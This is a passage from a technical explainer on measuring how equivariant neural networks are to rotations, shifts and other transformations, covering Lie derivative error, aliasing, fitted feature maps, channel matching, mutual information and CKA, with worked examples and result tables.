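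To estimate the length of Cᵢ, Gruver and colleagues draw vectors z of random normal numbers and average (z·Cᵢ)², which equals ‖Cᵢ‖² in expectation. For C = (3, 4), the expected average is 9 + 16 = 25, the square of the length. They used 100 random vectors and averaged the resulting lengths over 20 ImageNet images.

Errors from different layers can cancel, so the sum of these lengths is only an upper bound on the network's error. If one layer contributes (0.3, −0.3) and another (−0.2, 0.2), their lengths add up to 0.71, but the total error is (0.1, −0.1), which has a length of only 0.14. Removing a layer with a large contribution therefore won't necessarily make the network more equivariant.

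The contributions also depend on the action we assume for the hidden layer, but their total doesn't, because ρ₂ cancels in the first equation. Suppose two layers each return their input unchanged. If we assume that rotation leaves the hidden layer unchanged, the contributions at the point v = (3, 4) are (−4, 3) and (4, −3), which each have length 5 and cancel. If we assume that the hidden layer rotates with the input, both contributions are zero.

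Gruver and colleagues assume that when the input is transformed, the values in a feature map change position but stay in the same channel. This holds for an ordinary convolution under translation. But if a layer's filters are rotated copies of one another, rotating the input also moves their responses from channel to channel. The layerwise errors for rotation may therefore include some error that comes only from this assumption.

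### The aliasing theorem

Gruver and colleagues also proved how much translation error aliasing causes. Consider a row of pixels as a sum of waves, where the wave with n cycles has amplitude Hₙ. We shift the row by a distance tv, sample it on a coarser grid and shift it back. The first shift multiplies the wave by e^{−2πintv}. Sampling changes its frequency from n to Alias(n), so the second shift multiplies it by e^{2πi·Alias(n)·tv}. The derivative of the product at t = 0 is 2πiv(Alias(n) − n)Hₙ, and summing the squared magnitudes over all waves gives the theorem for one dimension:

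‖L(sampling)‖² = (2π)² Σₙ v²(Alias(n) − n)²|Hₙ|².

Waves that the coarser grid can represent contribute nothing, since for them Alias(n) = n.

On a grid of 8 samples, a wave of frequency 5 appears as frequency −3, a difference of 8. If v is one image width, the wave's contribution to the error has length 2π × 8 × |H|, or about 50|H|, so a shift of 1% of the image's width causes an error of about half the wave's amplitude. This agrees with the relative error for finite shifts, 2|sin(8πb)|, which is 0.497 at b = 0.01. The two differ for larger shifts. At b = 1/8, one sample spacing, the finite-shift error is zero, but multiplying the derivative by the shift gives 6.3. LEE therefore detects aliasing that whole-sample shifts miss, but it can't predict the error of a large shift.

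Frequency 7 appears as −1 on the same grid, which is also a difference of 8, so it contributes as much as frequency 5 at the same amplitude. When a layer halves the resolution, the error depends on how strong the waves above the new limit are, not on how far above it they lie. The published two-dimensional version leaves out a cross term when a wave aliases along both axes, so the one-dimensional form is safer to use.

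### Which layers contribute most

In the convolutional networks that Gruver and colleagues analysed in 2022, much of the translation error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers and Mixers, the patch embedding contributed the most, and the rest was spread evenly over the other nonlinear steps. In a transformer, those steps are self-attention, the fully connected networks and layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each token. Mixers replace self-attention with fully connected layers that mix the patches.

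The theorem explains why a patch embedding might contribute so much. Cutting an image 224 pixels wide into patches of 16 pixels leaves a grid of 14 samples, which can represent at most 7 cycles across the image, compared with 112 for the original pixels. But the patch embedding's large share also depends on the assumed action. ViT-Base, a common transformer, turns the 768 numbers in a 16 × 16 colour patch into a token of 768 numbers. If this step loses no information, and pixels shifted off one side re-enter on the other, then some linear action that mixes channels and neighbouring tokens describes every shift exactly. Under that action, the patch embedding would have no error, and the later layers would account for all of the same total error.

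For ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, Gruver and colleagues also computed each layer's share of the equivariance error for rotation, scaling and hyperbolic rotation, which stretches an image in one direction while squeezing it in another. The shares were almost identical to those for translation. They take this as evidence that aliasing is the main cause of the error in every case, since the network's design favours only translation.

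Geometry may partly explain the similar profiles. A rotation of 1° moves a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels. Within a 7 × 7 filter at that position, it moves the outermost pixels by only about 0.05 pixels relative to the middle. Away from the centre, a small rotation is therefore mostly a local shift, and so is a small change of scale. If these shifts dominate the error, we would expect similar profiles, so such profiles are weak evidence about whether the network has learned rotated copies of its filters.

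*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) later tested this diagnosis by changing a transformer's patch embedding, activation functions and layer normalisation to reduce aliasing. In the larger of two models, the share of predictions that stayed the same after a half-pixel shift rose from 89.8% to 99.4%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 82.0% to 81.8%. Training took 487 hours instead of 69. The result supports the view that these layers cause much of the error, but it doesn't isolate aliasing, because the new version also had no position embeddings and used wrap-around padding instead of zeros. The original model already used a kind of attention that preserves shifts, so the experiment also can't show how much ordinary self-attention contributes.

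### When zero error means equivariance

If the Lie derivative is zero everywhere, f_t never changes, which suggests that f is equivariant to large transformations too. Otto and colleagues prove this for continuously differentiable functions, provided the derivative is zero for every input and for enough generators to produce the whole continuous part of the group. This is sufficient for a connected group, such as the rotations, because every transformation in the group is a product of transformations that the generators produce (*Lie Transformation Groups*, 2015).

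Rotations and reflections together form a group with two separate parts, because no gradual rotation ends in a reflection. Otto and colleagues therefore require an additional check with one reflection. For example, the function x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ of two points doesn't change when both points rotate together, so its Lie derivative is zero everywhere, but reflecting the points reverses its sign.

Differentiability also matters because a classifier's predicted label is constant except at the boundaries between classes. Its derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists, even though a rotation can change the label. Gruver and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring class probabilities instead. ReLU networks have kinks, so they don't strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions. Interpolated rotations of a pixel grid don't quite form a group either, since two rotations of 15° blur an image more than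 one of 30°.

In practice, LEE averages over a dataset and is never exactly zero. A relation that Otto and colleagues give between the Lie derivative and larger transformations leads to

f_θ(x) − f(x) = ∫₀^θ ρ₂(t)⁻¹ Lf(ρ₁(t)x) dt.

The error for a rotation by θ is thus the Lie derivative accumulated over every angle from 0 to θ. The dataset may not contain the rotated images for most of these angles.

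The LEE can miss the effect of a large rotation. For the function in the first example, the Lie derivative −εy is zero at the point (1, 0), but a half-turn to (−1, 0) changes f from 1.1 to 0.9, because the derivative is nonzero in between. If all the data lay close to (1, 0), the LEE would be close to zero despite this change. Photographs are a similar case, since most are upright.

We can guarantee a small error for large rotations only if we bound the Lie derivative at every angle. If its length never exceeds m and the output action preserves lengths, the error for a rotation by θ is at most θm. In the example, m is 0.1 along the path, so the bound for a half-turn is 0.31. The actual error is 0.2. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for linear layers designed to be approximately invariant. The bound for rotations is π times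 a cut-off that limits the infinitesimal error, plus a remainder from the approximation.

Gruver and colleagues call LEE only a proxy for global equivariance, and note that global equivariance may not be desirable when it includes shifts of 75% of an image's width. In their survey of 410 models, tests with shifts of up to 10 pixels showed trends similar to LEE's. This supports using LEE as a proxy for moderate shifts, but not for large rotations.

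### Normalising the score

Multiplying a network's outputs by 10 multiplies its LEE by 100. Class probabilities can't grow this way because they add up to 1, but hidden features can. *Machine-learning hidden symmetries* (2021) had already divided a similar infinitesimal error by the squared length of the output. In *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025), Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues also divided by the output's length after finding that LEE varied greatly with the scale of an audio network's output.

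Their networks separate music into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds, and the transformation was a change in sampling frequency. They trained the networks at 32 kHz, using ten initial filter widths, and measured how much the separation worsened at 8 and 16 kHz. Networks whose performance fell more had lower normalised scores for the whole network, the opposite of what they wanted. When they measured only the component that assigns parts of the sound to each source, its score rose with the loss of performance. A low score for a whole network may therefore not predict how well the network handles larger transformations.

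### The point-cloud comparison

In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues published a comparison of four networks in which normalised LEE, computed as ‖Lf‖/‖f‖, gave a poor ranking. The inputs were point clouds (sets of points in space), and the group was all rotations about one axis. One network was exactly equivariant by design. The other three were ordinary fully connected networks: one trained on rotated data, one trained without rotations, and one untrained.

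They also used LieGG (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022), a method that extracts the generators of the invariances a network has learned and measures how invariant the network is to them. Lower values mean more equivariance in both columns of scores.

| Network | Normalised LEE | LieGG score | Size of input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.00000 | 5.92 |
| Trained on rotated data | 0.3702 | 0.0576 | 5.92 |
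| Trained without rotations | 0.6413 | 0.0685 | 6.10 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.1695 | 0.0083 |

LEE ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first, and these two errors have different causes. LieGG and CKA both put all four networks in the expected order.

Schlesinger and colleagues attribute the equivariant network's high score to a wrong assumption about how the group acts on its features. Suppose a layer's features are h(v) = v, so that they rotate with the input. If the experimenter assumes they stay unchanged, the Lie derivative is (−y, x), which has the same length as v. The normalised score is then 1, close to the 0.9999 in the table, even though the features are equivariant. With the correct action, the second term of the Lie derivative is also (−y, x), so the two terms cancel and the error is zero.

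Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed this with finite rotations of images. When they took the correct action from the software used to build an equivariant network, the error for a quarter-turn was zero to five decimal places. LieGG also depends on such an assumption, namely that the output is invariant. It gave a score of 0.437 to features that were exactly equivariant but rotated with the input.

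**Nearly constant features.** The untrained network has the opposite problem, which also affects output tests. A large constant part in the output lowers any error that is divided by the output's length. For points v on a circle of radius 1, for example, changing the output from v to f(v) = (10, 0) + v lowers this error from 1 to about 0.1. Supplying the correct action doesn't help when the output should be invariant, because the test already assumed invariance.

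A small input gradient alone doesn't prove that the untrained network's features are nearly constant. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that its gradient is more than 700 times smaller than the other networks', but dividing all of a network's outputs by 700 would shrink the gradient by the same factor and leave the normalised score unchanged. The score falls when the constant part of the output is large compared with the part that varies. If the varying part rotates with the input and is at right angles to the constant part, the constant part must be nearly four times as large to give a score of 0.25.

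Dividing by the typical distance between outputs for different inputs removes the effect of the constant, as it does in output tests. Dividing by the size of the Jacobian times the length of the input, as Rahman and colleagues do, also removes it. In the example, both denominators are about 1.41, so the score is 0.71 with or without the added constant. But h(v) = v would also score 0.71 if the experimenter expected invariance, so neither denominator corrects for assuming the wrong action on the outputs.

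A null baseline shows whether a score is informative. The experimenter obtains one by shuffling the pairs and comparing each output with the output for an unrelated transformed input. For f(v) = (10, 0) + v, the relative error under a quarter-turn is about 0.14. The shuffled error is also about 0.14, so the low value comes from the added constant.

Schlesinger and colleagues used such a baseline to test two image filters under quarter-turns, assuming that the outputs should stay unchanged. The Laplacian is exactly equivariant to quarter-turns and Sobel-X is not, but their errors were 1.49 and 1.40, and the shuffled error was about 1.41 for both. The baseline shows that this test can't distinguish the two filters, but it doesn't show which action would.

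The failure matters little for measurements of trained classifiers' probabilities, where the correct action is known. LEE also ranked the two trained fully connected networks correctly. The failure matters most for hidden layers of unconstrained networks, where no software can supply the action and the experimenter must estimate it from the activations or use a test that doesn't need it.

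## Fitting or matching how hidden features transform

Applying the output formula to a hidden layer requires first specifying how the transformation acts on that layer's features. Guessing this action is risky, as the Lie derivative tests showed. Two other methods estimate it from the activations. One fits a map from the original image's features to the transformed image's features. The other searches for channels that take over each other's responses when the image is transformed.

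### Fitting a map

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the fitting method, which they published in 2015. If φ(x) stands for a layer's features, they look for a map M with

φ(g·x) ≈ M φ(x)

for every image x. The mere existence of M means little. Any layer that loses no information has one, because we could recover the image from the features, transform it and run the layer again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore require M to be simple as well as the same for all images. They use a matrix A and a constant vector b, and minimise

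λR(A) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(φ(g·xᵢ), Aφ(xᵢ) + b).

Here ℓ is the prediction error on image i, R penalises complicated matrices, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because A has d² entries for a layer with d features. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on HOG, a hand-designed descriptor that counts edge orientations in small cells of an image. A half-turn only rearranges HOG's cells and orientations, so its exact effect on the features is known. They fitted about a million coefficients on 1,000 images and tested them on another 1,000. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly, and penalising large coefficients helped only partly. Allowing just five non-zero coefficients per predicted feature worked best, and only this sparse fit recovered the half-turn without error.

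They also restricted each prediction to an m × m neighbourhood around the place the feature came from. With neighbourhoods of up to 3 × 3 cells, all three regression methods did about equally well.

For convolutional networks, Lenc and Vedaldi built locality into a "transformation layer". The layer first moves the features at each position to where the transformation sends that position, then mixes the channels with a small convolution. For the mirrored filters a and b, the first step would reverse each feature map and the second would swap the two channels.

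A fitted map can be judged by its reconstruction error, which is the distance between predicted and actual features, or by its effect on classification. The classification test transforms the image, runs the network up to the chosen layer, applies a map meant to undo the transformation, and passes the output to the remaining layers to classify. The map is trained on labelled images while the network's weights stay fixed.

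### Results from AlexNet to DINOv3

In the 2015 experiments, AlexNet misclassified 43% of untransformed ImageNet validation images. The next table gives its error rates on transformed images, in per cent. Lenc and Vedaldi placed the map directly after each convolution, before ReLU, because fitting it after ReLU was harder.

| Position of the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling by 0.71 | Quarter-turn |
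|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44 | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 44 |
| Layer 2 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 46 |
| Layer 3 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 47 |
| Layer 4 | 44 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Layer 5 | 44 | 51 | 50 | 53 |

A map after the first layer removes almost all of the error added by a quarter-turn, and one after the fifth removes about two thirds. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers are more specialised and can't fully represent transformations that were absent from training. They also describe the network as already invariant to horizontal flips and rescaling. The table supports this for flips but not for rescaling, where a map lowers the error by 11 to 16 percentage points.

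Feature distance and classification error can rank maps differently. For vertical flips, from the third layer on, maps trained on labels gave much lower classification errors than maps fitted to the features, although the fitted maps reproduced the features more closely. A map with a small feature distance may therefore still make errors that affect the next layers, and a map trained on labels may help the classifier without reproducing how the hidden features transform.

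Lenc and Vedaldi then used the maps to count invariant channels, which are those a map predicts mainly from themselves. To find them, they replaced rows of the map with scaled rows of the identity matrix, keeping as many replacements as possible without worsening classification by more than 5%. Between the first and fifth layers, the share of invariant channels rose from 54% to over 99% for horizontal flips but fell from 44% to 22% for quarter-turns. AlexNet's training included horizontal flips but not quarter-turns.

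In 2019, Lenc and Vedaldi extended the classification test to VGG16 and ResNet-50. Transformations were easy to compensate for in the first few layers of all three networks and harder in fully connected layers. ResNet-50 did better than the other two in deep layers, which Lenc and Vedaldi attribute to its keeping a spatial grid for longer. They also tried a map that moves features to new positions without mixing the channels. For horizontal flips, this map worked as well as the full map in deep layers, so the channels there were already invariant. In early layers it made classification much worse, as we would expect if mirrored filters occupy separate channels.

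Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026), in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, applied a stricter version of the method to newer networks. After moving the positions, they applied the same linear map to each position separately. They compared this map with three more flexible models, the largest of which was a four-layer transformer that takes the whole feature map as input. On held-out images, the linear map often predicted the features of ConvNeXt and SwinV2, a vision transformer trained on labels, almost as well as the flexible models did. Rotations and mirroring were among the reliable cases at every depth they tested. The pattern was less consistent for DINOv3.

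### When a good fit means little

The first-layer results for AlexNet are weaker evidence of learned symmetry than they seem. Before ReLU, the first layer's output is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, and it turns 154,587 pixel values into 290,400 numbers. If this output preserves the whole image, some linear map describes the effect of a quarter-turn on it exactly, whatever the filters are. That map need not be local, but one could exist even for a layer of random filters. A good linear fit therefore shows that the layer preserved the image information, but doesn't show that training produced rotated copies of filters.

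An untrained copy of the network is a necessary control. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) measured how orderly the movement of features is when an object's hue rotates around the colour wheel. An untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868. Much of the order therefore came from the images and the architecture rather than from training.

Sun also tested a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles but was not fitted to any data. It beat the fitted operators at 15 of 42 sites on a geometric score of agreement with the true hue rotation. At each of those sites, applying it gave worse results in later computation than leaving the features unchanged. A geometric score therefore needs random operators as a baseline, and testing how the rest of the network processes the mapped features is less likely to give a bad operator a good score.

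Testing a fitted map on held-out images guards against overfitting, but it doesn't show that the transformation acts as a symmetry. The shared linear maps of Krey and colleagues also predicted the effect of repainting a car blue. Repainting has no inverse, because the original colour can't be recovered from the blue car, so it belongs to no group. A quarter-turn allows a further check, since applying the fitted map four times should restore the original features. The identity map also passes this check, so the check is useful only alongside accurate prediction.

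The starting image also matters. A map fitted from upright images to quarter-turned ones may fail when the image has already been turned. Sun found this kind of failure for hue. At five sites, the best operators with one fixed rule for the whole colour wheel did worse from new starting hues than copying the old features. Operators that changed with the current hue were 1.6 to 16 times as accurate as copying.

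A linear fit can also fail when the layer is exactly equivariant. Schlesinger and colleagues took features that a known matrix transforms and added squares of their weighted sums. Squaring a sum creates products of different features, and no matrix acting on the new features can transform those products correctly. The best fit left an error of about 0.7, compared with 1.0 for randomly paired images, although the original and transformed features still determined each other completely. An equivariant filter still scored better than a non-equivariant one, but judging by its error alone, the equivariant filter would seem to have failed.

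### Matching channels

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replace the fitted matrix with a search for transformed copies. For a quarter-turn, they run the original and the rotated image through the network. They then rotate the original image's feature maps so that corresponding positions line up, and compare channels. (Rotating the other set back instead gives the same comparison.) If f(X)_c is the map of channel c and T rotates a map without changing its channel, the two scores are

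invariance of c = S(f(TX)_c, T f(X)_c)

equivariance of c = max over c′ of S(f(TX)_c, T f(X)_c′).

S measures similarity. The invariance score compares a channel only with itself, while the equivariance score keeps the best match among all channels in the layer, so it is never lower than the invariance score. A layer's score is the average over its channels, and the experiments also average over 2,000 images and rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

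The invariance formula in the 2023 paper omits the T in front of f(X), which appears in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Motyka, 2022), the master's thesis behind the method. The T is needed because a rotationally symmetric filter produces a map that rotates with the image.

For S, Bruintjes and colleagues use the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each map's mean before comparing the patterns:

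S(u, v) = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / (‖u − ū‖ ‖v − v̄‖).

Earlier studies used cosine similarity, which doesn't subtract the mean. For example, the maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 1 to every value raises it to 0.86, although the active positions don't coincide. The Pearson correlation is −0.33 in both cases. Average activation differs between layers, so cosine similarity can make one layer look more equivariant than another merely because its average activation is higher.

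Bruintjes and colleagues scored each block of a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for invariance to quarter-turns. Across the blocks, scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for scores based on Pearson correlation.

The method was validated on two three-layer networks with hand-made filters. In one, every filter was a circular Gaussian, so each channel should be invariant. In the other, corners were cut out of these filters to make them rotated copies of one another, so the channels should exchange places. Both networks received perfect scores, as expected. These controls show that the method detects exact copies, but they don't show how high it would score a layer without any.

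### Three channels

The filters a = (1, 0, −1) and b = (−1, 0, 1) are mirror images of each other. We add a third filter, c = (1, 0, 0), which outputs the left pixel, and apply ReLU to the outputs of all three. The image is the row (0, 3, 1, 0, 2, 0), and its mirror image is (0, 2, 0, 1, 3, 0).

| Channel | Map for the original row | The same map, mirrored | Map for the mirrored row |
|---|---|---|---|
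| a | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| b | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |
| c | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 1) |

Now we correlate each map in the last column with every map in the column before it.

| Map for the mirrored row | With mirrored a | With mirrored b | With mirrored c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.58 | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| b | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.94 |
| c | −0.52 | 0.90 | −0.25 |

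Motyka sets negative scores to zero, which makes the invariance of this layer 0. The best matches are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90, so its equivariance is their average, 0.97. The method correctly pairs a with b, but it also matches c with b, which is not c's mirrored copy, because the formula allows two channels to share a match. If each channel could be matched only once, as in methods that reorder all of a network's channels together, c would have to match itself and the average would fall to 0.67.

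Yet the layer is exactly equivariant. Since a − b is the left pixel minus the right one, c − a + b is the right pixel, which is what c should output after mirroring. For our row, c − a + b is (1, 0, 2, 0), and mirroring that gives (0, 2, 0, 1), as required. Fitting a linear map could recover this rule with no error, but channel matching can't, because the mirrored version of c is a mixture of three channels.

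Such mixtures are common in some representations. Rotating either of a pair of Gaussian derivatives gives a weighted sum of the two at most angles, and Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find curve orientations that no single neuron represents. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) criticise channel-by-channel scores for treating units as independent when a layer encodes geometry in their joint activity.

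Setting negative scores to zero has a similar drawback. The outputs of a transformer block can be negative, and a channel that exactly reverses its sign would score zero unless another channel matched it. This does little harm after ReLU, where a channel can't simply change sign.

### Chance matches and the pixel grid

The false match between c and b is an extreme case, because maps with four positions often look alike. But choosing the best of many candidates raises the score in larger maps too. If unrelated maps have 64 independent positions, their correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The highest correlation then averages about 0.19 among 10 candidates, 0.32 among 100 and 0.4 among 1,000. Neighbouring values in real feature maps are similar, which leaves fewer independent positions and raises these numbers.

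Deeper layers usually have more channels and smaller maps, so a score of 0.4 can mean different things at different depths. This bias can't explain why wider networks scored lower in Bruintjes and colleagues' comparison, since it raises scores as width increases. It does affect the gap between the equivariance and invariance scores, which they interpret as a sign of rotated copies. An experimenter can reduce the bias by choosing each channel's partner on one set of images and computing the score on another. An untrained copy of the network has the same number of channels and the same map sizes, so its score can serve as a baseline.

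Channel matching also needs transformations that map the pixel grid onto itself, because it applies them to feature maps as well as images. Bruintjes and colleagues therefore exclude scaling by fractional factors and rotations other than quarter-turns. Motyka adds that colour changes have no counterpart on a feature map. After downsampling, even a whole-pixel shift of the image can fall between two positions on the feature map. Motyka rounds such shifts down, and the translation scores drop periodically as the shift grows.

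A fitted map can handle these cases because its first step interpolates between positions and its second can learn any linear change of the channels. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps for AlexNet at rotations between 0° and 90° and found intermediate angles slightly harder than 90°. They suspected that interpolation and image borders were the cause, so part of the difficulty may come from the test rather than the network.

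## Testing hidden layers without knowing how they transform

Fitting a map and matching channels both search for the hidden action, and either search can fail when the action has an unexpected form. In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require this search. If a layer is equivariant, its response to an image determines its response to the rotated image, and vice versa. The test therefore checks only whether the two sets of responses determine each other. An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Information Theory-Based Discovery of Equivariances*, linked equivariance to information theory by studying how far a system's input and output can be compressed together.

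### Normalised mutual information

Let Y be a layer's output for an image drawn at random from a dataset, and Y′ its output for the transformed image. The entropy

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

is the uncertainty about Y in bits, where p(y) is the probability of output y. The conditional entropy H(Y|Y′) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once Y′ is known. The mutual information is the difference, I = H(Y) − H(Y|Y′), and normalised mutual information (NMI) is

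NMI = 2I / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

Mutual information is symmetric, so I also equals H(Y′) − H(Y′|Y). Adding the two expressions for I and dividing gives

NMI = 1 − (H(Y|Y′) + H(Y′|Y)) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

NMI is therefore 1 only if Y and Y′ determine each other. In an equivariant layer, Y′ = g·Y, so Y determines Y′. The action has an inverse, so Y′ also determines Y. Both conditional entropies are then zero, and NMI is 1. A value below 1 rules out exact equivariance under any action, linear or not.

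An NMI of 1 doesn't establish equivariance. Suppose a dataset contains two images, u and v, for which a layer outputs 0 and 1. For their mirror images, it outputs 1 and 2. Each output in a pair determines the other, so NMI is 1. But v and the mirrored u both give 1, while their own mirror images give 2 and 0, so no action on the outputs can match mirroring the input. Adding the two mirror images to the dataset lowers NMI to 0.67, which shows that the layer isn't equivariant.

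If a dataset contains every transformed version of its images, a score of 1 for all transformations means that some action exists, but that action may be just a lookup table. A layer that gave each image a random serial number would score 1, because the number identifies the image, which determines its rotated copy and that copy's number.

### All 65,536 images

The Sobel-X test on every black-and-white 4 × 4 image used this score because there are few enough of these images to compute the probabilities exactly. Schlesinger and colleagues compared Sobel-X with the Laplacian, which subtracts a pixel from its neighbours in the same way in every direction. They reduced each filtered value to one of two levels, depending on whether it was above or below the median, and added up the levels in each quadrant of the image. A quarter-turn moves whole quadrants without changing their sums, so this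 simplification preserves the symmetry.

The Laplacian scored 1 at 90°, 180° and 270°. Its outputs have an entropy of 7.32 bits, and the output for the original image provides all 7.32 bits of information about the output for the rotated one. Sobel-X scored 1 only at 180°. It scored 0.195 at 90° and 270°, because after a quarter-turn it responds to edges that were horizontal in the original image instead of vertical ones. Its output for the original image then provides only 1.27 of the 6.49 bits needed to determine its output for the rotated one.

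The simplification is needed because mutual information becomes uninformative when a layer has too many distinct outputs. The next table compares NMI at a quarter-turn with its shuffled baseline. "Full resolution" keeps the two-level value at all 16 positions.

| Outputs compared | Distinct outputs | NMI | NMI after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel-X, quadrant sums | 139 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Sobel-X, full resolution | about 1,225 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
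| Laplacian, quadrant sums | 486 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Laplacian, full resolution | 45,707 | 1.00 | over 0.92 |
| No filter, full resolution | 65,536 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row every image has its own output, so even a random pairing is one-to-one. A hidden layer of a real network outputs thousands of continuous values and almost never gives two images the same output, so its NMI would be 1 whether or not it had learned any symmetry.

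### Centred kernel alignment

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use CKA, which compares patterns of similarity between images. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to compare networks trained from different random starting weights.

The computation begins with two matrices. Each row of X is the layer's output for one image, and the same row of Y is the output for the transformed image. After subtracting the mean from every column, we form the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between every two images. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables:

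CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Other versions replace the dot product with another measure of similarity. For a layer with a single feature, linear CKA is the squared correlation between its two sets of values.

Suppose the layer is equivariant and its hidden action is an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles. Then (Qx)·(Qx′) = x·x′ for any two outputs x and x′, so K and L are identical and CKA is 1. A value below 1 therefore means that the layer is not equivariant under any orthogonal action, though it may still be equivariant under another kind of action.

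CKA is 1 whenever K and L are proportional, which is again too weak a condition to prove equivariance. In the example with u and v, the outputs (0, 1) and (1, 2) are the same after centring, so CKA is 1 although no action exists.

The orthogonality assumption allows channels to swap places or change sign, but not to change scale relative to one another. The actions that Bökman and Kahl found for ReLU layers can include such rescaling. The mirrored filters a = (1, 0, −1) and b = (−1, 0, 1) show the effect. The table gives scores for three versions of the layer under mirroring, using the rows (3, 1, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 1).

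| Layer, with ReLU | Equivariant? | NMI | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | yes | 1 | 1 |
| a and 10b | yes | 1 | 0.27 |
| a alone | no | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Multiplying b by 10 makes no substantive difference, since the next layer can divide its weights on b by 10. But it lowers CKA almost to the score of the layer that isn't equivariant. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can distort CKA even more, and that linear CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function.

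Schlesinger and colleagues defend the assumption with a standard theorem that any linear action of a compact group, such as the rotations, is orthogonal in suitable coordinates. But a trained network need not use those coordinates, as the second row of the table shows. They also argue that departures from orthogonality should largely cancel when they compare two networks of the same architecture, one trained on rotated images and one not. This holds only if training on rotated images does not change the relative scales of the channels.

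For a ReLU layer, dividing each channel by its standard deviation over the dataset corrects this, provided that the dataset contains all the transformed images. If a transformation moves one channel's responses to another channel and multiplies them by ten, the second channel's standard deviation is also ten times as large. The division removes this difference in scale, so the action becomes a plain permutation, which is orthogonal. In the example, this restores the score of 1.

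### Chance agreement and other measures

A measure that ignored every invertible linear change of the features would avoid the scaling problem, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that it couldn't distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent features as there are test images. A linear map can turn any such layer's outputs into any other's, which is also why fitted linear maps overfit.

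Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) limits the problem by discarding directions in which the features vary little, then looking for correlated combinations of the rest. In the 4 × 4 test, it detected the Laplacian's equivariance after a badly scaled linear change, when CKA missed it. Schlesinger and colleagues still preferred CKA because SVCCA's correlations rise by chance when the number of features approaches the number of images, and SVCCA has no unbiased version.

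The standard formula for CKA also has a bias. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. With P features in both sets and N examples, it reduces to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

For 64 images and 1,000 features, this is 0.94, which an experimenter could mistake for near-perfect equivariance. In tests on brain recordings, Murphy and colleagues found that shuffling the images barely changed the biased score, while the debiased score dropped to zero. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a debiased score near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. Schlesinger and colleagues use the unbiased estimator and also report shuffled scores.

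### Where CKA fails

At a quarter-turn, linear CKA was 1 for the Laplacian and 0.002 for Sobel-X, while NMI for Sobel-X was 0.195. Sobel-X's responses to vertical and horizontal edges are almost uncorrelated, but one carries some information about the other that linear CKA does not detect.

Schlesinger and colleagues then randomly relabelled the Laplacian's outputs, giving identical outputs the same new label. Relabelling loses no information, so mutual information stayed at its maximum, but CKA fell close to its chance level. CKA's failure here is probably harmless in practice, because the next layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them, so it couldn't easily use randomly labelled outputs either.

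Squared features are more realistic, since some networks square a response to compute its strength. On the squared features where the linear fit had failed, linear CKA was 0.74 for the Laplacian and 0.007 for Sobel-X. It still separated the two filters clearly, but an experimenter who treated any score below 1 as a failure would have wrongly rejected the Laplacian.

Aliasing produces the opposite error. Schlesinger and colleagues used two methods to reduce the resolution of the feature maps in the equivariant model that had shown interpolation errors at a rotation of 114.6°.

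| Feature maps | Relative equivariance error | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| Reduced by dropping values | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| Blurred, then reduced | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

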